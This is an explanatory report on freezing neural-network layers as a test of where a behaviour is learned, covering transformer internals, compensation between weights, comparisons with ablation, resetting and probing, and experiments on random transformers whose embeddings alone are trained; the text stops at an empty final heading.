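# Freezing network layers during training as a test of where a behaviour is learned

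## The parts of a network, and what freezing does to them

Freezing part of a neural network means keeping some of its weights at their current values while training the rest. A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word. Its weights are the numbers in that calculation that training can adjust, and a large network has billions of them. Engineers often freeze weights to reduce the computation needed for training. Researchers also use freezing to investigate which part of a network learns a given behaviour. They freeze one part, train the rest on the usual data, and check whether the network still learns to, say, add numbers or balance brackets.

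A freezing experiment compares a network trained with some weights frozen to the same network trained on the same data with every weight free to change. The result is harder to interpret than it seems, because freezing some weights also affects what the others learn. The free weights may learn to do what the frozen ones would otherwise have done, which this report calls compensation. Whether and how far this can happen depends on what the parts of a network are and how they connect.

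### One token through a small transformer

Many of the experiments use transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. For example, a two-layer transformer might receive the input "b 2 c 3 b". The letters are labels and each digit is the value of the label before it, so the correct next token is "2". The token to trace through the network is the final "b".

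The input first passes through the embedding, a table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The model looks up the row for "b". Both copies of "b" have the same row, so something else has to mark their positions in the sequence. In the models in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024), a second table holds one row per position, and the model adds the two rows together. The result is a vector, a list of perhaps 1,024 numbers.

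That vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector that each token position carries through the network. Every later part computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, adopt this picture from Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) and infer that the final vector is the sum of the embedding and whatever each layer added. A direct path therefore runs from the embedding to the output, skipping every layer in between, and freezing those layers leaves it open.

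Each layer has an attention block and then a feed-forward block. Attention moves information between positions. It consists of several heads, and each head has a query matrix Q and a key matrix K, the query and key weights. The head multiplies the vector at the current position by Q to get a query q, and the vector at each position up to and including the current one by K to get a key k. The score of a position is the dot product q·k (multiply the two vectors number by number and add up), divided by the square root of the head's dimension. A function called softmax then turns the scores into shares that add up to one:

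share of position j = exp(score j) / sum of exp(score) over all available positions.

The literature calls these shares "attention weights", but this report uses "shares" because the model computes them afresh for every input, whereas an optimiser sets the network's other weights. Two more matrices, the value and output matrices, turn the vector at each position into a contribution that the head could add to the stream. The head multiplies each contribution by its share and adds up the results.

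Two attention heads can together predict "2" after the final "b". A head in the first layer copies information about the earlier "b" to the position of the "2" that follows it. A head in the second layer then matches the final "b" to that information and copies the "2". The second head is an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it.

The feed-forward layer, or MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a wide matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original width. Training cannot make the layer use information from other positions. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (2025) says that tokens interact in the attention layer and not in the MLP.

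Modern transformers normalise the vector before each block. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's numbers and divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each number by a trainable scale γ and adds a trainable shift β. These scales and shifts are a small fraction of the network's weights, and an experimenter can train them while freezing all the others.

The last layer's output goes through one more normalisation and then the unembedding, a matrix that turns the final vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax converts these scores into probabilities. If training has gone well, "2" gets most of the probability.

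### Training with some of the weights fixed

Before training, none of this works, because the matrices hold random numbers. Zhong and Andreas follow the usual practice of drawing them from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.02, or smaller for the feed-forward layers. Random values keep the units different from each other, since two units with identical incoming and outgoing weights would receive identical updates and stay copies.

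Training then needs a measure of error, called the loss. For a language model, this is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. If the vocabulary has ten tokens and the model gives each the same probability, the loss is about 2.3. If it gives the correct token a probability of 0.95, the loss is about 0.05. Gradient descent computes, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss specifies the correct output but not which weights should produce it. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) similarly remark in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that the task of next-token prediction tells us little about how a model performs it.

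Freezing closes off some of those options. Divide the weights into a frozen part F and a trainable part T, and write L(F, T) for the loss over the training data. Ordinary training looks for low values of L by changing both. A freezing experiment sets F to some value F₀ and leaves it there:

- ordinary training: minimise L(F, T) over F and T
- freezing: minimise L(F₀, T) over T only

F₀, the values of the frozen weights, may be random starting values or come from earlier training. Zhong and Andreas freeze every intermediate layer of a transformer at its random starting values and train only the embedding and unembedding. They call the result a random transformer. In *Dimensionality Reduced Training by Pruning and Freezing* (2023), Wimmer, Mehnert and Condurache call the share of frozen weights the freezing rate. In their notation, pruning, which deletes weights, is the special case F₀ = 0.

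Some weights described as frozen do not meet this definition. Many optimisers apply weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights toward zero even when the data give no reason to change them. Wimmer and colleagues describe one method that deliberately applies it to the "frozen" weights, so that they have shrunk away by the end of training. Running averages in some normalisation layers need similar care, since they are updated directly from the data rather than by the optimiser.

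A frozen layer's weights don't change, but data still pass forward through it, and the error signal still passes back through it to any trainable weights before it. In *Reservoir Transformers*, Shen, Baevski and colleagues (2020) compute gradients through the fixed layers to reach the earlier ones, but never update the fixed layers themselves. In PyTorch, a standard software library for neural networks, a flag on each block of weights switches off the gradient for those weights. This doesn't cut off earlier layers, a concern addressed in the forum thread *How does requires_grad work?*. PyTorch skips the gradient for the frozen weights but still computes the gradient for the layer's input whenever an earlier layer needs it.

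Two weights are enough to show the effect. Let the output be y = f·t·x, with t nearer the input, and let x = 1, t = 1 and f = 0.5, so the output starts at 0.5. The target is 2 and the loss is ½(y − 2)². Suppose f is frozen. It still affects the update for t, because the derivative of the loss with respect to t is (y − 2)·f·x = −0.75. Small steps raise t until it reaches 4 and the output is 2. In ordinary training both weights would change, and very small steps would end near t = 1.55 and f = 1.29. The output is the same in both runs, but in the frozen run t compensates for f by making the whole change alone. If f had been frozen at 0, the derivative for t would also have been 0, and t would never have changed.

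Much of the research on freezing aims at efficiency. Shen and colleagues cut training time by as much as 27% on one translation task, and a frozen random layer takes almost no storage, because the seed of the random number generator is enough to rebuild it. But freezing saves computation only during training, since the finished network has to run its frozen weights like all the others, as Wimmer and colleagues point out. Efficiency matters little when the aim is to locate a behaviour. In *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm* (2020), Frankle, Schwab and Morcos froze nearly everything in a set of image networks. They describe their goal as scientific and say that they did not expect competitive accuracy.

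### Frozen weights can still behave differently

A frozen attention head usually attends differently after training than it did before. Its behaviour depends on both its weights and the vectors that reach it, and training can still change those vectors.

Suppose a head works on vectors of two numbers, and its query and key matrices are frozen at the identity matrix, which returns any vector unchanged. The example omits normalisation, the division by the square root, and the current token's attention to itself. The current token has the vector (1, 0), so its query is (1, 0). Two earlier tokens, A and B, have the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1).

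| | Key A | Key B | Scores | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 and 0 | 0.73 and 0.27 |
| After training | (0, 1) | (3, 0) | 0 and 3 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

At first the head draws mostly on A. Training then changes the embeddings, moving A to (0, 1) and B to (3, 0). The head now draws almost entirely on B, although its query and key matrices haven't changed. In a real transformer, normalisation would remove the advantage B gets from its longer vector, so more of the change would have to come from the directions of the vectors.

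*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) writes the scores between all pairs of tokens in a head as a product of four matrices: the embedding, the query matrix, the key matrix, and the embedding again. If only the query and key matrices are frozen, the scores can still change as the embedding trains. In later layers, the vectors also include what earlier layers added, so training any of those earlier layers can change the scores too.

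Freezing the query and key matrices still limits what a head can compute. With both matrices at the identity, the score between two tokens is the dot product of their vectors, which is the same in either order. If "b" scores 3 against "c", then "c" scores 3 against "b", whatever the token embeddings are. Ordinary training could break this symmetry by giving the two matrices different values. Random matrices lack this symmetry but have another limit. A head usually compresses the stream into far fewer dimensions, and differences between tokens that fall outside the directions it picks up have no effect on its scores. Trained embeddings can move information into those directions but can't change which directions the head picks up.

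### Ablation, resetting and probing

Freezing differs from other ways of linking a behaviour to part of a network mostly in when the experimenter intervenes and whether the rest of the network can adapt.

Ablation disables one part of a finished network without further training. The experimenter replaces the part's output with zeros, with its average, or with its output on some other input, and measures how much the prediction changes. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeros and noise can push a network into states it never enters in normal use, so some of the damage comes from the replacement itself. They also report the opposite problem, "self-repair", in which later components immediately compensate for the missing one. Even without these problems, ablation differs from freezing because it tests what the finished network relies on, not where the behaviour was learned. In a random transformer,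 ablating a layer that still has its random weights may well make the behaviour collapse, even though that layer learned nothing.

In a reset test, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, trained image classifiers normally, then returned one layer at a time to its starting values and measured the error without retraining. In a small fully connected network that recognised handwritten digits, resetting the first layer was very damaging, while resetting any one later layer did little harm. Replacing any layer's values with fresh random numbers instead reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. The network could therefore do without what any one later layer had learned, but it still depended on the particular random values that layer had started from. Resetting all the later layers together did serious damage, even though resetting any one of them alone did not.

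Zhang and colleagues also compared resetting with freezing. They used ResNets, image networks built from stages of blocks that, like transformer layers, mostly add their output to a running signal. They reset one block at a time and averaged the results over every block except the first in each stage. In a second condition, they froze all of those blocks at random values before training, and in a third, they left them out of the network. The numbers are error rates on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs.

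| Network | Ordinary training | One block reset | Blocks frozen | Blocks left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 34.7% | 38.5% | 44.4% | 41.5% |
| ResNet-101 | 32.8% | 33.8% | 36.0% | 41.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 31.7% | 32.4% | 35.8% | 41.5% |

The last column is constant because the three networks differ only in how many of these blocks they have, so removing the blocks leaves the same small network. The trainable part is also the same in every row of the "frozen" column. Only the number of random blocks grows, yet the error falls by more than eight points, so untrained random layers can evidently help the layers that learn. ResNet-50, however, did worse with frozen random blocks than with no blocks there at all, so a frozen layer can't be assumed to be neutral.

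Probing leaves the network unchanged. The experimenter records activations, the intermediate vectors that the network produces as it runs, and trains a small classifier to predict some property from them, such as whether a word is a noun. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information but not that the network uses it, as Ferrando and colleagues stress, and a strong enough probe may learn the task itself instead of finding the answer in the activations. A probe is an extreme case of freezing, with the whole network in F and only a readout in T. Training a readout on an untrained network is also one of the oldest ideas in the field.

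### Random features before transformers

The perceptron of around 1960 already worked this way. Frankle and colleagues describe it as learning a weighted sum of "associators", each of which compares the input with a random vector. Random vector functional links followed in the 1990s. Gallicchio and Scardapane (2020), in *Deep Randomized Neural Networks*, write them as f(x) = β₁h₁(x) + β₂h₂(x) + …, where the functions h are random and fixed and training sets only the coefficients β. That leaves an ordinary regression problem, which a computer can solve in one step without gradient descent. Reservoir computing applied the idea to sequences in the early 2000s. *Dynamics and Computational Principles of Echo State Networks* (2025) describes Jaeger's version, the echo state network, in which a large random network with internal loops takes in a signal over time and training changes only the output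 weights. Rahimi and Recht showed in 2009 that weighted sums of random features performed nearly as well as the standard classifiers of the day. At about the same time, Jarrett and colleagues found that random convolutional filters, the small pattern detectors of image networks, worked about as well as fully trained ones on some vision tasks when combined with a trained readout. On audio classification, Gallicchio and Scardapane report that random convolutional networks beat some hand-designed features but stayed well behind trained networks.

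Shen and colleagues attribute the success of such methods partly to a 1965 theorem of Cover's, which shows that points become easier to separate with a flat boundary when a non-linear function scatters them into a high-dimensional space. A large enough random layer therefore gives a linear readout many features to combine, though the readout cannot change the features themselves. In these older designs the trainable weights come after the random ones, so the frozen part is isolated, meaning that training cannot change its inputs. In a transformer with trainable embeddings, the frozen part is exposed, because its inputs shift during training, as the vectors for A and B did.

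## What it shows when the behaviour still emerges, and when it fails to

Suppose a researcher freezes one part of a network, F, trains the rest, T, and the network learns to add numbers anyway. It is tempting to conclude that ordinary training doesn't put addition in F. That conclusion is the strongest of three claims that the result might support:

- The capability claim: with F at these values, some setting of T produces the behaviour, and training reaches it.
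- The dispensability claim: under the conditions of the experiment, the network can acquire the behaviour without any learning in F.
- The location claim: in ordinary training the network does not learn the behaviour in F, so the changes to F's weights contribute nothing to it.

If the behaviour still emerges, this directly establishes the capability claim, because the trained network is an example of it. It also establishes the dispensability claim, but only for the frozen values, size of T, data, optimiser and length of training used. The dispensability claim is only about learning, so F may still compute something useful at its frozen values, as the random blocks in the deeper ResNets did on ImageNet.

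The frozen run doesn't show where the behaviour was learned in the run where F was free to change, because it contains no information about how F changed in that run.

### Two weights that share the work

A network with two weights is enough to show the gap. Let the output be y = a·b·x and the target 2x, and start both weights at 1. For x = 1 the loss is ½(2 − ab)². Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the weights change at these rates:

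da/dt = b(2 − ab)

db/dt = a(2 − ab)

In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) derived the same pair of equations for a general target and showed that a² − b² stays constant throughout training. Here, a² and b² both grow at the rate 2ab(2 − ab), so their difference stays at its starting value of zero. The weights therefore stay equal, and training ends when each reaches √2, about 1.414. In the previous section, t and f ended at unequal values because the difference between their squares also stayed constant, at 0.75.

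| Run | Final a | Final b | Output for x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.414 | 1.414 | 2 |
| a frozen at 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| b frozen at 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Ordinary training, then a reset to 1 | 1 | 1.414 | 1.414 |
| Ordinary training, then b reset to 1 | 1.414 | 1 | 1.414 |

The network still learns to double its input when either a or b is frozen, because the free weight compensates for the frozen one. When neither is frozen, both weights contribute equally to the learning. Using the freezes to locate the behaviour would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that it is learned in neither a nor b, even though the network has no other weights.

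Unlike freezing either weight, the reset test shows that each weight learned something. Returning either one to 1 removes 0.586 of the 1.0 that training added to the output. The two losses add up to more than the whole gain because the weights multiply each other, so the reset test doesn't divide the gain exactly between them either.

The problem gets worse with depth. According to the survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), layers that start out balanced in this way stay balanced however many there are. If ten weights in a row all start at 1, ordinary training takes each of them to about 1.07. If any one is frozen, the other nine end at about 1.08, so training would succeed in all ten single-weight freezing experiments. Resetting one weight after ordinary training lowers the output only from 2 to 1.87, while resetting all ten returns it to 1. Zhang and colleagues'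 digit classifier behaved similarly, in that it still worked after any one later layer was reset, but not after all of them were reset together.

Related rules hold in less artificial networks. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (2018) proves that gradient flow preserves, at every neuron, the difference between the squared size of the incoming weights and that of the outgoing weights. This rule is exact only for infinitely small steps, as *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025) makes explicit. The two-weight example holds for any step size, because two equal weights receive identical updates.

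### Successes in larger networks

Zhang and colleagues found a similar disagreement between freezing and resetting in ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. After ordinary training, they reset every block except the first in each stage, all at once, and the deeper networks did badly. But when they instead froze the same blocks at random values from the start of training, ResNet-152 misclassified 9.17% of the test images, against 8.54% after ordinary training. So the finished network relied on what those blocks had learned, although it could have learned the task nearly as well without training them. Leaving the blocks out altogether gave an error of 9.23%, so even the random blocks contributed little on this task.

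A success can also mislead about T, because a behaviour can seem to be located in a small part of the network just because training that part is enough to produce it. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this inference on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads. Earlier work had used probes to pick out 16 heads that seemed to encode whether an answer was true, and had made the model more truthful by adding a fixed vector to their outputs. Doing the same to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect, which seemed to confirm that truthfulness was located in the chosen heads.

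Wang and Veitch then replaced the fixed vector with a small trained edit, leaving the model's original weights unchanged. Training the edit at the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as training it with no restriction on which heads it could use. Training it at 16 random heads often worked just as well. They also tried 24 single heads picked at random, and five matched the unrestricted training. None of the five had scored highly on the probes.

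Alpaca was already trained, so the edit may only have had to redirect existing knowledge, whereas a small trainable part in a random network would have to do much more. The chosen heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores. Even so, five different heads can't each be the only place where the model stores truthfulness, and a researcher who had trained just one of them would not have found out about the other four.

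### Why a freeze can fail

A behaviour's failure to emerge is no easier to interpret. As with t and f, b can compensate if a is frozen at 0.5 but not if a is frozen at 0. The architecture, the data and the choice of what to freeze are the same in both runs, so the failure comes from the frozen value. A researcher who tried only 0 might wrongly conclude that the network must learn doubling in a.

Even when the behaviour fails to emerge because F needed to change, the failure may not show where the network learns the behaviour. Ordinary training that starts at a = 0 and b = 1 ends near a = 1.25 and b = 1.60. The first weight, a, had to leave zero to pass on a usable signal, but with a fixed at any other value, training b alone could have produced the doubling.

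The optimiser may also fail to reach a solution that exists. When a is frozen, the error shrinks in proportion to exp(−a²t), where t is training time (the step size multiplied by the number of steps). The table gives the time needed to remove 99% of the initial error.

| Frozen value of a | Value b has to reach | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 18.4 |
| 0.01 | 200 | about 46,000 |
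| 0 | none works | never |

At a = 0.01, a perfect solution exists, but a run stopped at time 100 would have an output of about 0.03 and would look like a failure. Weight decay would also pull b back toward zero long before it reached 200.

Chance can also affect which layer seems to matter. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026), a two-layer transformer took 19,500 steps to learn a hard version of addition. Freezing the output layer for the first 1,000 steps raised this to 33,500, while freezing the input layer lowered it to 11,500. A researcher who stopped at 25,000 steps would have recorded a failure with the output layer frozen and a success with the input layer frozen. But in a rerun with a different random seed, both freezes delayed addition. Starting a freeze partway through training carries a further risk, because restarting the optimiser can itself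 disturb learning. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) guards against this by continuing each run from its saved optimiser state, learning-rate schedule and data order.

T may also be too small. Suppose the network has two inputs and two outputs, with targets 2x₁ and 3x₂, and a single trainable weight b multiplies both inputs. If the frozen weights are both 1, the best value of b is 2.5, which is wrong for both outputs. A second trainable weight would solve the task without any learning in F. Saxe and colleagues describe the general result for linear networks, which is that a hidden layer of N units can capture only the N strongest relationships between inputs and outputs.

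Capacity also affects how much ordinary training uses each layer. When Zhang and colleagues widened their fully connected networks, resetting the later layers did less harm. The effect was weaker on CIFAR-10, a harder task than recognising digits. A layer that is dispensable in a wide network may therefore be necessary in a narrow one.

So there are at least four explanations for a failed freeze:

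- the particular values of the frozen weights block the behaviour
- the trainable part is too small for the job
- a solution exists, but the optimiser did not reach it in the time allowed
- the network really does have to learn something in F

Researchers usually want to establish the last explanation, which becomes believable only as the others become unlikely. A failure that persists across many random draws of F, with a larger T and much longer training, is far better evidence for it than a single failed run.

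### Causes with backups

Philosophers have struggled with a similar problem for decades. On David Lewis's 1973 account, one event causally depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second, a condition often called the but-for test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that Lewis took dependence to be enough for causation but not necessary. Suppose two assassins aim at a dictator, and one holds fire on seeing the other pull the trigger. The shot kills the dictator, who would have died without it because the other assassin would have fired. This is preemption, in which one cause produces the outcome and prevents a backup from acting. In overdetermination, both causes operate and either would have been enough, as with two fatal shots at the same moment. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic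 Explanation* (2026) notes that both cases defeat the but-for test, since removing either candidate cause alone leaves the outcome unchanged.

A freezing experiment is a but-for test on learning, with T as the backup. In ordinary training, whatever F learns reduces the error, and so reduces the pressure on T to learn the same thing. Unequal learning rates make the preemption almost complete. *Get rich quick* (2024) gives the quantity that stays constant in a two-layer model when each layer has its own learning rate, written η. For two single weights it is

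η_b·a² − η_a·b².

If both weights start at 1 and a learns a hundred times faster than b, ordinary training ends with a at about 1.97 and b at about 1.01, so a does nearly all the learning. If a is frozen, b still goes to 2, but more slowly. The behaviour therefore still emerges when the weight that does nearly all the learning in ordinary training is frozen. Freezing a is the extreme case of the same formula, with η_a set to zero, so the quantity that stays constant is a itself.

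Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies these ideas to interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally. Mueller argues that researchers who disable one component at a time will systematically miss redundant causes. The examples of preemption include "backup heads", attention heads that take over when another head is disabled. Mueller also cautions against exaggerating the problem, because when several components promote the same output, their effects usually add up, so each still makes a measurable difference. As of 2024, nobody had shown true simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model.

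That reassurance doesn't apply to freezing. In the two-weight network with equal learning rates, each weight measurably affects the finished network, yet the network learns just as well with either one frozen. A backup head can only compensate for a disabled head if it already exists, whereas a frozen network can build a backup throughout training. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes the general point that a part may still have had a causal role even if the behaviour survives an intervention on it.

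One philosophical remedy is to stop the backup from responding. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's hits first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the empty space. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, but only because Billy's rock would then have hit it. The remedy is to hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock missed and remove Suzy's throw. The bottle then survives, which identifies her throw as the cause. The encyclopedia calls this "freezing" the surroundings, which is confusing here because the remedy holds the backup still, while a freezing experiment leaves it free. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) uses Joseph Halpern's version of the remedy, which allows the other variables to be held only at their actual values.

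The reset test comes close to this. It keeps T at its values from ordinary training and undoes the learning in F. With b held at 1.414, returning a to 1 lowers the output, so a counts as a cause.

But the reset test can err in the opposite direction. Suppose a drifts from 1 to 0.5 for reasons unrelated to the task, and b rises to 4 to compensate. Resetting a to 1 doubles the output to 4, which is wrong, even though the drift in a never helped and T had only adapted to it. Freezing tends to hide learning in F, and resetting can make an irrelevant change in F look important, which is one reason for the combined designs described later.

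### "Interventional" rather than "causal"

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) changed the wording of their claims because of doubts like these. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, they studied grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to get new ones right. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 97 and used a normalised entropy to measure how evenly its internal vectors spread across the available directions. In all ten runs, this entropy fell below about 0.61 before the network generalised.

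To test whether the fall in entropy mattered, the researchers kept it from collapsing by blending 10% of another example's vector into each example's own at every training step. The models generalised at step 19,420 on average, compared with 14,360 in ordinary training. Mixing might also have changed the overall size of the weights, so in 30 further runs the researchers rescaled the weights so that their size changed as it does in ordinary training. The average rose to 22,664 steps among the 28 runs that generalised.

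Earlier versions of the paper called this evidence causal. The current one calls it interventional, though one proposition still has the heading "Causal role of entropy collapse". Truong and colleagues changed the wording because they had not ruled out other explanations for the delay. Mixing may alter how gradients flow through the network, change the running estimates that the optimiser uses to scale its steps, or interact with the softmax in attention. They think a fully causal claim would require randomly varying the entropy while controlling everything else about training, which they believe nobody has done for any proposed explanation of grokking.

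The new word is more cautious, but it doesn't identify the problem very precisely. Mueller observes that interpretability researchers usually call a method causal when it involves an intervention, and by that standard the experiment qualifies. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) places ablation on the middle rung of Judea Pearl's "ladder" of causal questions, which rises from association through intervention to counterfactuals. The researchers chose when to mix the vectors, so there is little doubt that mixing caused the delay, at least in the larger set of runs, but it is uncertain whether it did so through entropy. All ten networks in the original mixing condition also generalised eventually, which makes the researchers' claim that the collapse is necessary hard to defend.

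With enough repetitions, a freezing experiment can establish how freezing the layers F affects the outcome, which is all that the capability and dispensability claims require. The location claim is a counterfactual about a particular run. It says whether the behaviour would have been there without what F learned, given everything the trainable layers T learned in ordinary training. Freezing F changes what T learns, so the experiment can't hold T's learning fixed as the counterfactual requires.

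## Training only the embeddings, and training everything except them

Researchers who study the internals of fully trained transformers often find orderly procedures, such as ones for arithmetic or for looking up a value earlier in the input. Training may build these procedures from scratch, or a random network may already contain some version of them. To distinguish these possibilities, Zhong and Andreas trained only the embedding and unembedding of random transformers, so whatever the layers between them contributed had to be there from the start.

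### Four tasks with random layers

The main networks had two layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers, and they faced four tasks:

- Modular addition: given a and b, output the remainder when a + b is divided by 199. Training used 95% of the 39,601 possible pairs, and the test used the rest.
- Needle-in-a-haystack: read up to 30 markers, each followed by a value, then output the value of the one marker that appears again at the end.
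- Decimal addition: add two ten-digit numbers, with all digits in reverse order so that carrying runs in the direction of reading.
- Parenthesis balancing: decide whether a string of up to 60 parentheses is balanced.

For every task except modular addition, each training batch contained newly generated examples, so memorizing answers would have helped little. The trainable part made up 0.8% of the network in modular addition (203,776 weights, against 25.2 million frozen ones) and less than 0.4% in parenthesis balancing.

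The table gives the median test accuracy over ten runs with different random starting values. The LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a sequence one token at a time and updates an internal memory at each step. It was fully trainable, like the "full" transformers.

| Task | Random, width 1,024 | Random, width 16 | Full, width 1,024 | Full, width 16 | LSTM, width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
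| Modular addition | 100% | 1.3% | 100% | 97.2% | 100% |
| Needle-in-a-haystack | 100% | 7.5% | 100% | 12.0% | 99.5% |
| Decimal addition | 100% | 26.6% | 100% | 67.5% | 53.0% |
| Parenthesis balancing | 100% | 87.3% | 92.3% | 100% | 100% |

The wide random transformers solved all four tasks. They beat the wide fully trained network on parenthesis balancing, though Zhong and Andreas attribute this to the trained network's poorly chosen training settings. Parenthesis balancing is also the least demanding of the four tasks. A transformer whose attention just added up all the positions so far scored 97.3% on it, but 17.7% on the needle task and 26.4% on decimal addition.

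The success of embedding-only training depended heavily on width. With 16 dimensions, full training still reached 97.2% on modular addition, while training the embeddings alone reached 1.3%. A transformer's random layers therefore need to be wide enough to contain many random functions that training can select from, and the transformer architecture is not sufficient by itself.

Zhong and Andreas also examined how the trained networks worked internally. On the needle task, the two layers worked as in the "b 2 c 3 b" example, with an induction head in the second, although training never changed the attention matrices. In modular addition, the number embeddings formed circles, as they do in fully trained networks, and two diagnostic measures suggested that the networks used the "Clock" algorithm known from fully trained ones.

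### Which of the embeddings have to learn

The embeddings are three tables, one for input tokens, one for positions, and one for outputs (the unembedding). In further runs at width 1,024, Zhong and Andreas also froze some of these tables.

| Task | Only the unembedding trained | Only token and position embeddings trained | Only token embeddings and unembedding trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition, training pairs | 47.9% | 68.3% | 100% |
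| Modular addition, test pairs | 0.4% | 1.2% | 100% |
| Needle-in-a-haystack | 17.7% | 100% | 98.5% |
| Decimal addition | 27.3% | 100% | 48.5% |
| Parenthesis balancing | 92.3% | 100% | 100% |

Training only the unembedding, as in older random-features designs, fell short on every task. In modular addition, the network memorized nearly half of the training pairs and did no better than guessing on new ones. A linear readout can't extract the answer from what the random layers produce when their inputs are also random, and the layers become useful only when training can change those inputs.

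The other two columns suggest what the codes contribute. Accuracy on decimal addition dropped to 48.5% when the position embeddings stayed random, presumably because the network has to line up matching digits of the two numbers and only the position embeddings identify each digit's place. Modular addition failed when the unembedding stayed random. A random unembedding assigns unrelated directions to the answers 5 and 6, so it doesn't reflect the circular order of the numbers. This may be why the network memorised pairs instead of learning the rule.

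### Subspace selection

Zhong and Andreas call their explanation subspace selection. A subspace is a limited set of directions within a larger space, like a flat sheet within a room. A random layer computes nothing recognisable over all 1,024 dimensions, but its behaviour on some small subspace may happen to match the task. On their account, training finds input codes that keep the computation inside such a subspace and output codes that read the answer from it.

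This requires tasks that need little working space at each position, such as parenthesis balancing. If each opening parenthesis counts as +1 and each closing one as −1, and xᵢ is the running total at position i, then the string is balanced exactly when the final total is 0 and no earlier total is negative. An attention head that attends evenly to all positions so far computes the average, xᵢ/i, and a second layer can find the position where this is lowest. A few numbers per position are enough for a string of any length. For modular addition, Zhong and Andreas describe a two-layer solution that needs only six dimensions.

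To test the account, they measured how much of the variation in a network's internal vectors lay along its ten most variable directions. If the variation were spread evenly over 1,024 dimensions, any ten would hold about 1% of it. The three figures in each table cell are for the vectors after the embedding, layer one and layer two.

| Task | Random transformer | Fully trained transformer |
|---|---|---|
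| Modular addition | 72.9%, 63.6%, 44.7% | 42.0%, 21.5%, 13.8% |
| Needle-in-a-haystack | 31.3%, 30.0%, 21.5% | 35.5%, 83.5%, 47.7% |
| Decimal addition | 55.1%, 72.7%, 63.5% | 45.3%, 87.0%, 87.3% |
| Parenthesis balancing | 74.9%, 85.8%, 80.9% | 72.0%, 99.4%, 98.2% |

The vectors in the random transformers are concentrated in ten directions. The ten most variable neurons held less than 5% of the variation, so these directions are spread across many neurons and training has not just picked out a small subnetwork. But on three of the four tasks, the fully trained network's vectors were even more concentrated after passing through its layers. Low-dimensional computation therefore seems to reflect the tasks more than how a network learned them. Like a successful probe, the measurement doesn't show that the network uses those ten directions to compute its answer.

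The two kinds of network differ more clearly on language modelling. In four-layer models of width 512, the top ten directions accounted for 31.7% of the variation after the last layer of the random transformer, compared with 17.6% in the fully trained one. The random model also performed much worse, as one would expect if it were confined to a space too small for the task.

A more direct test varied the size of the space that the task needed. Zhong and Andreas generated small random transformers with three layers and widths from 4 to 128, enlarging their weights so that their outputs depended strongly on the input. They then trained the embeddings of a separate random transformer to imitate each one's output probabilities on random sequences of 40 tokens. The error rose sharply as the target's width went from 12 to 16 to 32, and full training did far better on wide targets. This is the best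 evidence for subspace selection, but it isn't conclusive, because a wider target has not only more dimensions but also more weights, and so more detail to imitate.

### What the embeddings cannot hold

Some tasks can't be solved by a short procedure. Zhong and Andreas assigned a random value from 1 to 512 (9 bits) to each of 262,144 pairs of numbers and trained two-layer networks of width 128 to memorise the values. The fully trained network recalled 80.5% of them, or 2.88 bits per trainable weight. The random transformer recalled 4.5%, or 0.41 bits per trainable weight. It had about 40% as many trainable weights, which explains only part of the gap in recall.

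The figure of 0.41 doesn't hold for all random transformers. In the modular-addition run with a frozen unembedding, the network memorised 68.3% of its training pairs without learning the rule. By the same accounting, it stored about 1.9 bits per trainable weight, with a width of 1,024 instead of 128. Wider random layers evidently also make the embeddings more effective as storage.

On TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by language models, full training reached a loss of 1.35, while a random transformer of width 512 reached 2.64. These losses correspond to perplexities of about 4 and 14 (perplexity is the exponential of the loss, roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between). The random model's stories were mostly grammatical and kept returning to the right character, but their sentences hardly followed from one another. The model had about 10 million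 trainable weights, and a fully trained network of width 32 did about as well with 0.7 million, so the number of trainable weights can't explain the random model's worse performance.

### Is the ability already there?

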